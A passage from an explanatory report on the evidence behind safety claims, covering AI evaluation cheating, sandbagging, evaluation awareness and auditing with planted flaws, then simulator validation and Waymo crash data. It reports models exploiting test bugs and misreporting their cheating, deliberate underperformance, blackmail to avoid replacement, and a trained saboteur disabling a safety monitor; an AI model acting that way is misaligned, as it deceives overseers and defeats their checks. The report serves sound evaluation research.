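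CAISI reports that models solved the task by cheating in at least 0.3% of its Cybench logs and 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. Every model that AISI tested for cheating attempted it, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4. The two institutes' figures are hard to compare because the tasks differ and CAISI's are lower bounds that count only cheating that succeeded.

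Evaluators cannot just ask the model whether it cheated, because AISI found that models did not reliably report their cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that, when asked afterwards, the models said less than half the time that their cheating was wrong.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

The treatment of cheating made a much larger difference in June 2026, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated on the same type of harness. It counts a run as cheating if the model improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task disallows. In one task, the model used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed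 the expected answer.

METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. Its tasks do not give reliable readings above 16 hours, and discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

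None of the intervals covers the full range of estimates. The interval for the standard method, 5 to 40 hours, excludes both of the other estimates. The interval for discarded attempts is very wide but excludes 11.3 hours. Each interval describes how much the estimate might vary with a different sample of tasks under one scoring rule, so it doesn't show how the estimate would change under another rule.

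A simpler example shows why more data would not help. Suppose a model makes 1,000 attempts at tasks that take an expert 16 hours. It solves 300 properly, fails 300 and cheats on 400. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluators discard those attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the attempts are independent, the 95% intervals are 27% to 33%, 46% to 54%, and 67% to 73%. More attempts would narrow all three intervals but would not reduce the differences between the three rates. Judging by these tasks alone, the 50% time horizon could be below 16 hours, about 16 hours or above it, depending only on how the evaluators count cheating.

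The choice of how to count cheating mattered far less for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Its estimate when cheating counts as success is well inside the standard method's interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

Each rule assumes something about what the model would have done without the shortcut. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model would never have solved the task, and counting it as success assumes that the model always would have. Discarding the attempts assumes that the model would have succeeded about as often as it did in the others. All of these assumptions are probably wrong. METR's standard method, counting cheating as failure, gives the lowest estimate of the model's ability, so it is the least cautious way to support a claim that a model is too weak to be dangerous. It is better to close the loopholes and run the tasks again. Clearer instructions might also help, since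 METR believes that the wording of prompts and tasks can influence how often models cheat.

METR still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it does not rest on METR's own measurement, and part of the evidence came from the model's developer. OpenAI also had to approve the published assessment. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but it warns against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

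### Deliberate underperformance

Cheating usually makes a model look more capable than it is. A model could also do badly on purpose to look less capable, which researchers call sandbagging. This would seriously undermine a claim that the model can't do something, because a deliberate failure and a real one can produce the same wrong answer.

Most evidence about sandbagging is artificial. When METR built MALT, it searched its existing runs for natural examples and found none, so it instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform in various ways and used those transcripts. Some models in MALT did give up with plenty of budget left, including one that stopped after using about half of its tokens on a task that people and other models had completed. But METR warns that behaviour like this can have an entirely benign explanation.

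METR looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that included the model's written reasoning. The monitor flagged seven, and reviewers judged all seven to be false alarms. Only 31 of the transcripts came from RE-Bench, a test of AI research skills that contributes to the time horizon. The others came from scenarios about misbehaviour. Finding no sandbagging in the 31 RE-Bench runs would put the 95% upper bound on its rate at about 9% if the runs were independent and typical and the check would have caught every case. But the monitor had caught only 79% of METR's artificial examples, which raises the bound to about 12%.

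METR calls its evidence weak. It expected that the model could easily tell when METR was testing it, and it relied partly on statements from OpenAI that it did not verify, including that nobody had artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. The most reassuring evidence is perhaps that the result fitted the trend and the model's scores on other benchmarks. A more capable model would have to underperform by plausible amounts on many different tests to produce that pattern.

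Reading the model's reasoning helped monitors detect sandbagging in MALT but made little difference for cheating. METR suspects this is because cheating has to appear in what the model does, such as the code it writes, while sandbagging often does not. Some sandbagging probably cannot be detected from transcripts, so evaluators also need other checks, such as stronger elicitation and trials on models that researchers have deliberately made to sandbag.

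### Evaluation awareness

If a model recognizes that it is being tested, it may behave differently than it would in real use, which threatens the test's validity. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. They measure it in several ways, and the results are easy to confuse.

The simplest check is to count how often the model mentions a test in its written reasoning. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (September 2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, reported that this rate rose from 2% to 20.6% in one experimental training run. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the same month, reported such remarks in about 13% of the transcripts from an automated audit. In June 2026, METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol but gave no rate. These counts miss any recognition the model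 does not write down, so a rise could mean that the model recognises more tests or only that it mentions them more often.

Researchers can also ask a model directly whether it is being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a 0.83 probability of rating a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. People scored 0.92, and chance is 0.5. Models did better on transcripts of agents than on chats. However, asking the question raises the possibility of a test, and a model that can answer it may never consider whether it is being tested during an ordinary task.

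An AI system can learn a lot about a test from the environment it runs in. In April 2026, AISI described an AI agent that, from inside an isolated test environment, identified AISI by name and inferred who was operating it.

None of this shows that a test result is wrong. A model may write that it is in a test and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. The result is biased only if recognising the test changes the behaviour that the test measures. Let a be the share of test runs in which the model recognises the test, r₁ its failure rate in those runs, and r₀ its failure rate in the others. The measured rate is

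a × r₁ + (1 − a) × r₀.

If recognition causes the whole difference between r₀ and r₁, and the model never mistakes real use for a test, its failure rate in use is r₀. The test then understates that rate by a × (r₀ − r₁). Suppose r₀ is 5% and r₁ is 1%. If the model recognises 20.6% of the tests, the measured rate is 4.2%, which is close to 5%. If it recognises 90% of them, the measured rate is 1.4%. If r₁ equals r₀, there is no bias, however often the model recognises a test.

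Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025) compared runs of one version of a scenario in which Claude Opus 4 could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the runs where it stated that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in a test. This difference does not prove that the belief caused the behaviour. Something else in a run might have influenced both, or the model might have written that the situation was real because it was already heading towards blackmail.

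Experiments that change a model's awareness of being tested give better evidence. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported causal evidence that covert misbehaviour is less common when a model is aware of a test and more common when it is unaware. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals in Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with recognising a test, misbehaviour increased in some settings. These findings matter most for a safety claim because they concern what the model does, although the size of the effect is uncertain because such interventions may also disturb other things in the model.

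### Realistic and artificial versions of a test

Evaluators without access to a model's internals can look for the same effect by writing each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one without. However, evaluators may overlook some signs. Dubois and colleagues mention that error messages in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful tasks, showed file paths containing the word "benchmark", which researchers discovered only later.

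Suppose evaluators write 400 such pairs, and the model takes a forbidden action in 8 of the artificial versions and 24 of the realistic ones, including 6 pairs where it does so in both. The rate rises from 2% in the artificial versions to 6% in the realistic ones. Since the model takes the action only in the realistic version of 18 pairs and only in the artificial version of 2, the 95% confidence interval for the difference is about 1.8 to 6.2 percentage points. A safety claim about real use should rely on the 6% rate from the realistic versions, with its own interval.

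Making a scenario more realistic usually changes other things too. It may make the scenario longer, or give the model a stronger reason to misbehave. Evaluators can include a third version with different wording but the same obvious signs of a test. If that version also raises the rate by 4 points, the original difference probably has little to do with realism. They should also check that the model mentions tests less often in the realistic version. If it does not, finding no difference in behaviour is weak evidence that awareness has no effect.

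### Written reasoning as evidence

Many of these checks depend on the reasoning that a model writes before it acts, and this record can be incomplete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions. When a hint changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, the model mentioned the hint in its reasoning only about 25% of the time. In AISI's cyber tests, models often cheated with no reasoning about it in the transcript.

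A written plan to cheat is strong evidence of cheating, but the absence of one is much weaker evidence of honesty. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is deliberately underperforming, and that if it is, its reasoning would reveal this 25% of the time. If the reasoning shows no sign of it, the chance falls only to about 7.7%. If the reasoning would instead reveal it 90% of the time, the chance falls to about 1.1%.

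How a developer trains the model affects which of these figures is closer to the truth. If training penalises reasoning that looks bad, the model may learn to omit that reasoning but continue the behaviour. METR therefore credits OpenAI for not training against GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning. METR was also somewhat reassured by how openly the model misbehaved, since this suggests that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too.

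That argument makes good behaviour harder to interpret. If a later model shows far fewer problems, it may be safer, or it may have learned to avoid detection. METR says an ordinary evaluation before release cannot determine which, because that requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

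## Experiments that plant faults to test the test

METR found no sandbagging in GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This result is some evidence that the model wasn't sandbagging, because METR had also tested its monitor on artificial examples. Without that test, nobody could tell whether the monitor found nothing because there was no sandbagging or because it couldn't detect any.

In a positive control, experimenters plant known faults in systems, give the systems to testers who don't know what the faults are, and measure what share of the faults they find. This detection rate is secondary evidence for any later claim that the same test found nothing. The experiment should also include systems without faults, because otherwise testers who report a fault in everything would get a perfect detection rate.

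Experimenters can sometimes plant the fault in the results instead of the system. *CleanScore* (2026) does this to test an audit for leaked benchmark questions. The audit compares a model's answers on the public questions with its answers on other versions of them. *CleanScore* edits the recorded answers to give the model an advantage of known size on the public version, then repeats the audit. With 100 source questions, the audit never detected an advantage of ten percentage points or less, and it detected a 20-point advantage only 4% of the time. A clean result from an audit that small is therefore almost no evidence against leakage.

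### Mutation testing

Software engineers have planted faults on a large scale for decades. A mutation tool makes many copies of a program, called mutants, each with one small change, such as a deleted statement or a "less than" in place of a "greater than". Engineers run their tests on every mutant, and the mutation score is the share that the tests catch. If a mutant passes every test, the tests have a gap, unless the change doesn't affect what the program does.

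The score is useful only if tests that catch mutants also catch real mistakes. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) checked this with 230,000 mutants and 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five Java programs. For each real fault, they compared a set of tests with the same set plus one test that exposed the fault. If the larger set also caught more mutants, the mutants represented that fault to some extent.

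This happened for 262 of the faults (73%). Of the other 95 faults, 25 needed stronger versions of the usual small changes and 7 needed new kinds of change. For the remaining 63 (nearly 18% of all the faults), Just and colleagues could find no obvious kind of small change that would have worked. Fixing 37 of these meant modifying or rewriting the algorithm. The share of faults that mutants miss could be higher, because the sample contains only faults that developers had noticed and could reproduce with a test.

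Mutation scores are still a reasonable way to compare sets of tests. Sets with higher scores were better at detecting real faults, and the score predicted this better than the share of the code that the tests ran. But a set of tests that catches 90% of mutants won't necessarily catch 90% of real faults.

How faults are made also affects how closely they resemble real ones. Andrews (2005) concluded that mutants resemble real faults, while hand-planted faults seemed harder to detect than real ones. The evidence was thin because only one of the eight programs studied contained real faults. Just and colleagues also describe a replication that used a different mutation tool and found only a weak correlation for that program.

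### Four teams and a hidden objective

Researchers can plant a flaw in a language model through training. They call the result a model organism, after the animals biologists study in place of people. In March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues published *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, in which four teams investigated a model without knowing what was wrong with it. The model's hidden objective was to get high scores from reward models, the programs that score answers during training, even where those scores were mistaken.

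The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only send the model messages, did not. This difference in access probably explains much of the difference in results. When Anthropic later gave the same problem to AI agents, it found that tools for searching the training data and inspecting the model's internal activity were the key to solving it.

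Anthropic used agents partly because people can play such a game only once before they know the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the objective in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. The developers had used this game to improve the agents, so the figures may be too high for other models. A different agent uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had planted in test models, but a person had to pick out those behaviours from many suspicious conversations.

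### Detection rates in AuditBench

Researchers need to plant more than one flaw to see how detection varies between flaws. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 versions of the model Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 planted behaviours. The behaviours included flattery, made-up citations and a subtle preference for Russia's interests. An AI agent investigated every version 16 times with each set of tools and ended each run with ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

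| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus results from an automated search for bad behaviour | 30.9% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity meant to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Chat, plus many answers whose opening words a helper model had written | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus many user messages that the audited model had written | 53.2% |
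| Chat, plus many pieces of plain text for the model to continue | 58.0% |

In the last three rows, a helper model prepared a varied batch of inputs. When the agent had to write the inputs itself, the same three techniques were no better than ordinary chat. In two-thirds of the runs where the agent could ask the model to continue plain text, the agent never did. The low detection rate was therefore partly due to how the agent used its tools.

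The way the researchers planted the flaw made a similar difference. Averaged over the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and 22.2% for the hardest group, which had learned it from example conversations and more strongly resisted admitting it. The best tool reached 86.6% on the easiest group, but on the hardest group no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

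Some behaviours were also much easier to find than others. With ordinary chat, the agent identified excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but identified a habit of deferring to mistaken users in only 17 of 64. Each success rate in the table comes from 896 runs on only 14 behaviours, so the rate for a new behaviour is much less certain than 896 independent runs would suggest.

Detection rates can also change quickly as tools improve. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a new honesty-promoting tool, a kind that did badly in AuditBench. On the models trained with documents, an agent with the new tool succeeded 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 42% to 44% for an agent without it. Those models are easier to audit, so the tool may do less well on the others.

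AuditBench is easier for the agent than a real audit. The agent knows that there is a planted behaviour to find, and it can make nine wrong guesses without penalty. All 56 models also have a planted flaw, so the benchmark cannot measure how often the agent would report a flaw in a model without one.

### Games that include sound models

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested auditors on sound models as well as faulty ones, and the auditors did badly. In this AISI experiment, a red team prepared five models, two of which sandbagged, meaning they deliberately underperformed on some tests. The red team also gave models distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They flagged all three sound models and one sandbagger, and cleared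 the other sandbagger.

In a second phase, the auditors could also train the models. They caught the sandbagger they had missed, but still classified only two of the five models correctly. Training on a single correct demonstration restored both sandbaggers to full performance, but it sometimes improved sound models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The method is more useful to a developer who only needs to know what a model can do.

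Anthropic got a better result in an easier test. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lightweight version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model and cites in its published risk reports. The team had trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic, though not to hide it, and used two other models without this training. When one of the three saboteurs had to repair a failing safety monitor, it switched off the monitor's ability to detect anything.

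An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a researcher then had two hours to decide which of five models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly. The agent's own reports and average scores revealed only one of the three saboteurs, because thousands of transcripts with milder problems obscured the evidence against the other two. The researcher found that evidence by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for bad or bizarre behaviour.

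With three detections out of three, the exact 95% interval for the detection rate is 29% to 100%. This interval applies only to saboteurs like these. Treutlein and colleagues point out that a model could escape detection if it sabotaged more subtly, or if it recognised the audit and behaved well until it was over.

### How much a clean audit lowers the risk

Bayes' rule shows how much a clean audit should change someone's mind. Let p be the chance of a flaw before the audit, d the detection rate, and f the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound models that the audit flags. If the audit finds nothing, the remaining chance of a flaw is

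p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)].

If a model has a 10% prior chance of having a flaw, and an audit detects the flaw 75% of the time with no false alarms, a model that passes the audit still has about a 2.7% chance of having the flaw. Of 1,000 such models, 100 have the flaw and the audit misses 25. It clears these 25 along with the 900 models without the flaw, so 25 of the 925 cleared models have it.

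If the 75% comes from three successes in four trials, its exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The remaining chance of a flaw is about 8% at the lower end, close to the original 10%, and under 0.1% at the upper end.

Even this wide range overstates what the experiment by Marks and colleagues shows. One of the four teams had far less access than the others, so the teams were not identical trials. All four also investigated the same model, so their results are evidence about how often teams find that particular objective. A fifth team would add little information about other flaws.

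False alarms weaken a clean result too. If the audit in the example also flagged half of all sound models, it would clear only 450 of the 900, and the chance that a cleared model was flawed would be 25 in 475, or 5.3%. If it flagged sound models as often as flawed ones, a clean result would leave that chance at 10%.

The prior matters at least as much, and it is usually a judgement. With the original 75% detection rate and no false alarms, an audit that finds nothing lowers a 50% prior probability of a fault to 20%, and a 1% prior to about 0.25%. Two people with these priors can agree about everything in the audit and still disagree about whether to release the model.

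Repeating the audit helps only if the second attempt can find what the first one missed. If two independent audits, each with a 75% detection rate, both find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls from 10% to 0.7%. But if the second always misses the same flaws as the first, the chance stays at 2.7%, where it was after one audit. The AuditBench results suggest that misses repeat. On one model with a bias against AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, but in 15 of 16 when a helper model supplied the opening words of answers. A second audit should therefore use different tools.

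If a model has a 10% chance of containing a flaw, an audit that finds nothing brings that chance below 1% only if its detection rate is above about 91%, assuming it never raises false alarms. To show such a rate with 95% confidence, auditors must find all of 32 independent planted flaws, which is more than twice the number of behaviours in AuditBench.

### Do planted flaws resemble natural ones?

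All of these calculations assume that auditors find natural flaws as often as planted ones, but auditors may find natural flaws more often or less often.

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones because researchers usually create them with a short burst of training on a single behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that this changes a small, readable part of the model, whereas natural flaws might be more spread out. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) tested how much the planting method matters. They used seven training methods to give small models harmless habits, such as a preference for Italian food. For each habit, they adjusted the training so that the resulting models showed it about equally often.

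Detection still varied widely. One method mixed the planted examples into a normal stage of the model's training, which is closer to how a natural flaw might arise, and the resulting habits were often among the hardest to detect. In the same study, new models learned the habits from the first models' answers. One tool, which describes a model's internal activity in words, identified the habit 41.1% of the time in the original models but only 16.3% in the new ones. If natural flaws are more like those in the new models, the usual experiments make auditing tools look much better than they are. The study did not test larger models with harmful flaws, where the effect might be different.

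Planted flaws may also be harder to find than flaws that arise on their own. The red team in the AISI game built its models specifically to defeat the auditors. Taylor and colleagues suggest that a model that came to sandbag on its own might be easier to catch if it reasoned about its strategy in writing, or harder if it adapted to the auditors' methods. In Anthropic's game, even the sound models misbehaved more than the company's released models, which made the saboteurs harder to identify. But the saboteurs also sabotaged some unrelated coding work, which exposed them.

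Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) found in *How to train your model organism* that planting a flaw in a model can damage its general abilities, and that this damage is related to how easily auditors find the flaw. They audited 163 models with planted biases in their medical answers. Among the models with a racial bias, those with better medical knowledge revealed more about the bias, while among the models with a gender bias, those with better conversational ability revealed less. Because the effects go in both directions, researchers can't correct every detection rate by the same factor.

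Wang and colleagues propose checking each model with a planted flaw before using it to test an audit. The flaw should appear when it is supposed to and not otherwise, the model should keep its general abilities, and its reasoning and internal activity should look like those of the original model. These checks can rule out some poor imitations, but a model that passes them could still differ from one with a natural flaw.

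Another response is to plant flaws in many ways, as Sheshadri and colleagues recommend, and to pay most attention to the lowest detection rate. For AuditBench, that is 22.2% rather than 51.3%. Natural flaws could be even harder to find, but auditors would at least avoid choosing the planting method that gives them the highest score. Poor results are also informative, because if auditors can't find a saboteur that makes no effort to hide, there is little reason to trust them to find one that does.

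The best evidence would come from comparing planted flaws with natural ones, as Just and colleagues did for software. Researchers could collect flaws that were discovered only after a model's release, then give the model to auditors who had not heard about them. Anthropic's agents have found some natural behaviours, including a tendency of Claude 4 models to drift into what the company calls "spiritual bliss". But nobody knows how many others the agents missed, so these finds don't give a detection rate.

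Until such a comparison exists, auditors can calculate how much their conclusion depends on planted flaws resembling natural ones. Suppose that, as with the software faults, planted flaws fail to represent 18% of natural ones, and that the audit finds 75% of the natural flaws that are represented and none of the others. The overall detection rate falls to about 62%, and the chance that a flaw remains after a clean audit rises from 2.7% to 4.1%. There is no particular reason to expect the software figure to apply to language models. If planted flaws represent only half of the natural ones, the remaining chance is 6.5%.

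## Evidence from simulation and from systems in use

A simulator can test a car in thousands of pedestrian encounters overnight without endangering anyone. The results are useful evidence only if the simulator accurately models the factors that determine the outcome. If its brakes are realistic but its camera images are too clean, the results can support a claim about stopping distance, but not one about whether the car detects a pedestrian at dusk.

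### Checking a simulator against reality

Engineers check whether a simulation is valid through a process called credibility assessment. They write down what they need to find out from the simulation, run the same cases physically and in the simulator, measure the differences, and record which conditions the comparison covered.

Suppose the claim is that a car stops before it reaches a pedestrian who steps into the road. Engineers stage this 20 times on a test track with a dummy, then simulate each run with the same speed, distance and road surface. On average, the simulated car stops 0.2 metres further from the dummy than the real one, and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3 metres. If the simulated car stops 0.4 metres from the dummy, the real car would hit the dummy about a quarter of the time. To bring that chance below 2.5%, the simulated car must stop about 0.8 metres from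 the dummy.

That margin applies only to conditions like those on the track. If all 20 runs used an adult-sized dummy on dry asphalt at 30 to 50 km/h, they don't show how accurate the simulator is in rain, at 70 km/h or with a child. If the engineers used these runs to tune the simulator, they also need new ones for the comparison. Otherwise the differences will look too small.

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets technical rules for approving fully automated vehicles, requires a credibility assessment of the simulation tools a manufacturer relies on. The assessment covers what the simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the driving system and its operating conditions. United Nations guidelines on validating automated driving take nearly the same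 approach. UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping, requires manufacturers to show that a simulation is valid for the scenario in question and, as part of this, how well its outcomes correlate with physical tests.

How accurate a simulator has to be depends on what people will do with the result. V&V 40, a 2018 standard for medical devices from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, calls for stricter checks as risk rises, where risk combines how much the simulation influences a decision with how serious a wrong decision would be. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2023 guidance on simulation in medical-device submissions is built around the same idea. A car simulation needs modest checks if it only helps engineers choose which scenarios to stage on a track, but much stronger ones if it is the main evidence that the car will stop for a child.

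Testers can also save time by making danger more common in the simulator than on the road. *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* describes simulated traffic in which other drivers behave more dangerously than usual, so that the automated car crashes in about 1 test in 22. To recover the ordinary crash rate, the researchers multiply each crash by

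(probability of those events in ordinary traffic) / (probability of those events in the dangerous traffic).

If a reckless lane change is 1,000 times as common in the dangerous traffic, each crash it causes counts as a thousandth of a crash. The weighted rates for all five types of crash matched those from ordinary simulated traffic, to within the experiment's precision of about 30%. Both sets of rates came from simulation, so the match supports using dangerous traffic as a shortcut, but it doesn't show that the simulator is realistic. If the simulated "ordinary" drivers are more careful than real ones, both estimates will be too low.

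Data from road driving can include simulated events. When a safety driver takes over from an automated car, the developer can't observe what the car would have done, so it may simulate the outcome. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) covers 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators in the cars, and the only collision in which Waymo's car ran into the vehicle ahead was simulated.

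### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. On 24 September 2026, it reported that its cars had driven 270 million miles without a driver and had 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than its benchmark for human drivers, a difference of 841 crashes. These figures imply about 185 crashes, compared with about 1,025 for the benchmark. Chance variation in a count of 185 would move the reduction only between about 79% and 85%. The 1,025 is an estimate, so most of the doubt is about whether the benchmark covers similar roads and counts crashes in the same way.

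*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), a peer-reviewed paper by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues at Waymo, compares Waymo's crash rates over 56.7 million miles with human benchmarks for eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where the rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% interval 87% to 99%).

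The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American car insurers fund, paid for and carried out its own comparison. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas between 2021 and 2024. Their study is a preprint that they have submitted to a journal. Rates are per million miles:

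| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate | Human rate | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| With a non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Side-on or at an angle | 23 | 0.46 | 1.18 | 0.39 (0.26–0.59) |
| Ran into the vehicle ahead | 2 | 0.04 | 0.43 | 0.09 (0.02–0.37) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
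| Involving a cyclist | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

Waymo's overall crash rate was 68% lower, but the strength of the evidence varies by crash type. The interval for being hit from behind just includes no difference, and three crashes with cyclists are far too few to show whether Waymo does better or worse there.

The IIHS study is not fully independent of Waymo. It uses the company's own mileage figures, and Teoh and Kidd had previously written a checklist for such studies with a group that included Waymo researchers. But Waymo's true crash rate would equal the human rate only if the company had overstated its mileage about threefold.

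### Which crashes count

During the study period, a federal order required operators of automated vehicles to report even minor contact. Human drivers leave many crashes unreported, including about a third of those with injuries. Kusano and colleagues therefore added an estimate of unreported crashes to the human figures. If a third of human injury crashes go unreported, this correction raises the human rate by half, and a reduction of 82% with the correction would be 73% without it.

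Teoh and colleagues instead read the operators' accounts of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and all three discussed the remaining cases. Their judgements affect the result more than sampling does:

| Driverless Waymo incidents counted | Number | Waymo's rate compared with the human rate |
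|---|---|---|
| All, including trivial contact | 372 | 83% higher |
| Reportable or possibly reportable | 64 | 68% lower |
| Reportable only | 25 | 88% lower |

Counting all 372 would be unfair to Waymo, because the human figures include only crashes that reached the police. The two rates would be equal only if the researchers had been wrong to exclude 139 of the 308 Waymo incidents they left out, or 45%. Across all operators, the federal data recorded police involvement in 16% of the incidents the researchers excluded. Adding back 16% of Waymo's 308 would still leave its rate 44% below the human rate.

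In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) repeated the IIHS study's judgement of which incidents were reportable, using a language model and a written set of rules. The model classed 26.8% of incidents as reportable or possibly reportable, compared with 21.6% in the IIHS study. If Waymo's count rose in the same proportion, to about 79, its crash rate would still be 61% lower.

A harder problem is that operators write the accounts. Jang found that the model dismissed 17.9% of crashes in which an airbag had deployed, because the account never mentioned the airbag. The IIHS researchers avoided this error by counting every crash with an airbag deployment in the federal data, but they still relied on the accounts for many other details.

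More objective criteria have their own biases. Counting only crashes that end with a tow doesn't remove all the trivial ones, because operators also tow automated vehicles that are barely damaged but can't resume driving themselves. In the federal data, only the automated vehicle was towed in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle was towed in 159. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, reversing crashes made up about ten times as large a share of automated vehicles' crashes as of human drivers' crashes, but none remained when he counted only tows of the other vehicle.

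### Roads, passengers and insurance claims

Waymo's cars did not run driverless on freeways during the study period, so the IIHS researchers removed freeway crashes and miles from the human data. They also compared Waymo with human drivers in each city. Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 3% higher, but that figure is based on two crashes. Applying each city's human rate to Waymo's mileage there gives an overall reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities has little effect on the result.

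The smaller reduction in San Francisco may reflect how police record crashes. About 53% of the human-driver crashes recorded there involved an injury, compared with 29% in Phoenix, which suggests that San Francisco police record a smaller share of minor crashes. If so, the recorded human crash rate is too low, and the comparison understates Waymo's advantage. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than the human rate.

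Matching Waymo and human crash data by city still leaves differences in the roads driven. About 48% of Waymo's crashes happened where the speed limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. The researchers could not correct for this because they had no mileage data broken down by speed limit. The San Francisco benchmark also includes Oakland and other areas outside Waymo's territory.

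Another criticism is that empty cars make Waymo's injury rate look better because they have nobody inside to injure. Of the 64 crashed Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 were empty. Six of the empty cars were in crashes with a known or possible injury, compared with 15 of the 33 cars with people inside. If the empty cars' crashes had involved injuries as often as the others, the number of crashes with a known or possible injury would rise from 21 to about 29, and Waymo's rate of such crashes would be 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. Teoh and colleagues point out that exposing fewer people to injury can itself be a benefit, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel it.

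Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't depend on police records. Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared liability claims over 25.3 million miles. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than the general driving population. Compared with people driving recent cars with modern driver assistance, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so Waymo's advantage does not come mainly from having newer cars.

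The claims are a separate source of data, but Waymo published the study, and three of its six authors also worked on the 56.7-million-mile comparison. Claims also depend on fault. A driver who runs into the back of a Waymo car has little reason to claim against Waymo, so this evidence is weaker on crashes that the car helps to cause without being liable.

Some critics say the human benchmark is too low, as Streetsblog USA does in the title of *Report: Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026). Teoh and colleagues agree that crashing less often than people does not make a car "safe", since the human figures include drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers, but they argue that comparing the cars with the way people actually drive is still legitimate. A claim that Waymo is as safe as a sober, attentive driver would need a different benchmark.

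These results also do not apply to other companies. In *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), Chen and Shladover compared driverless cars in San Francisco with human ride-hailing drivers. Waymo's crash rate was lower than the human benchmark, but its competitor Cruise had a much higher rate.

### One failure rate for many conditions

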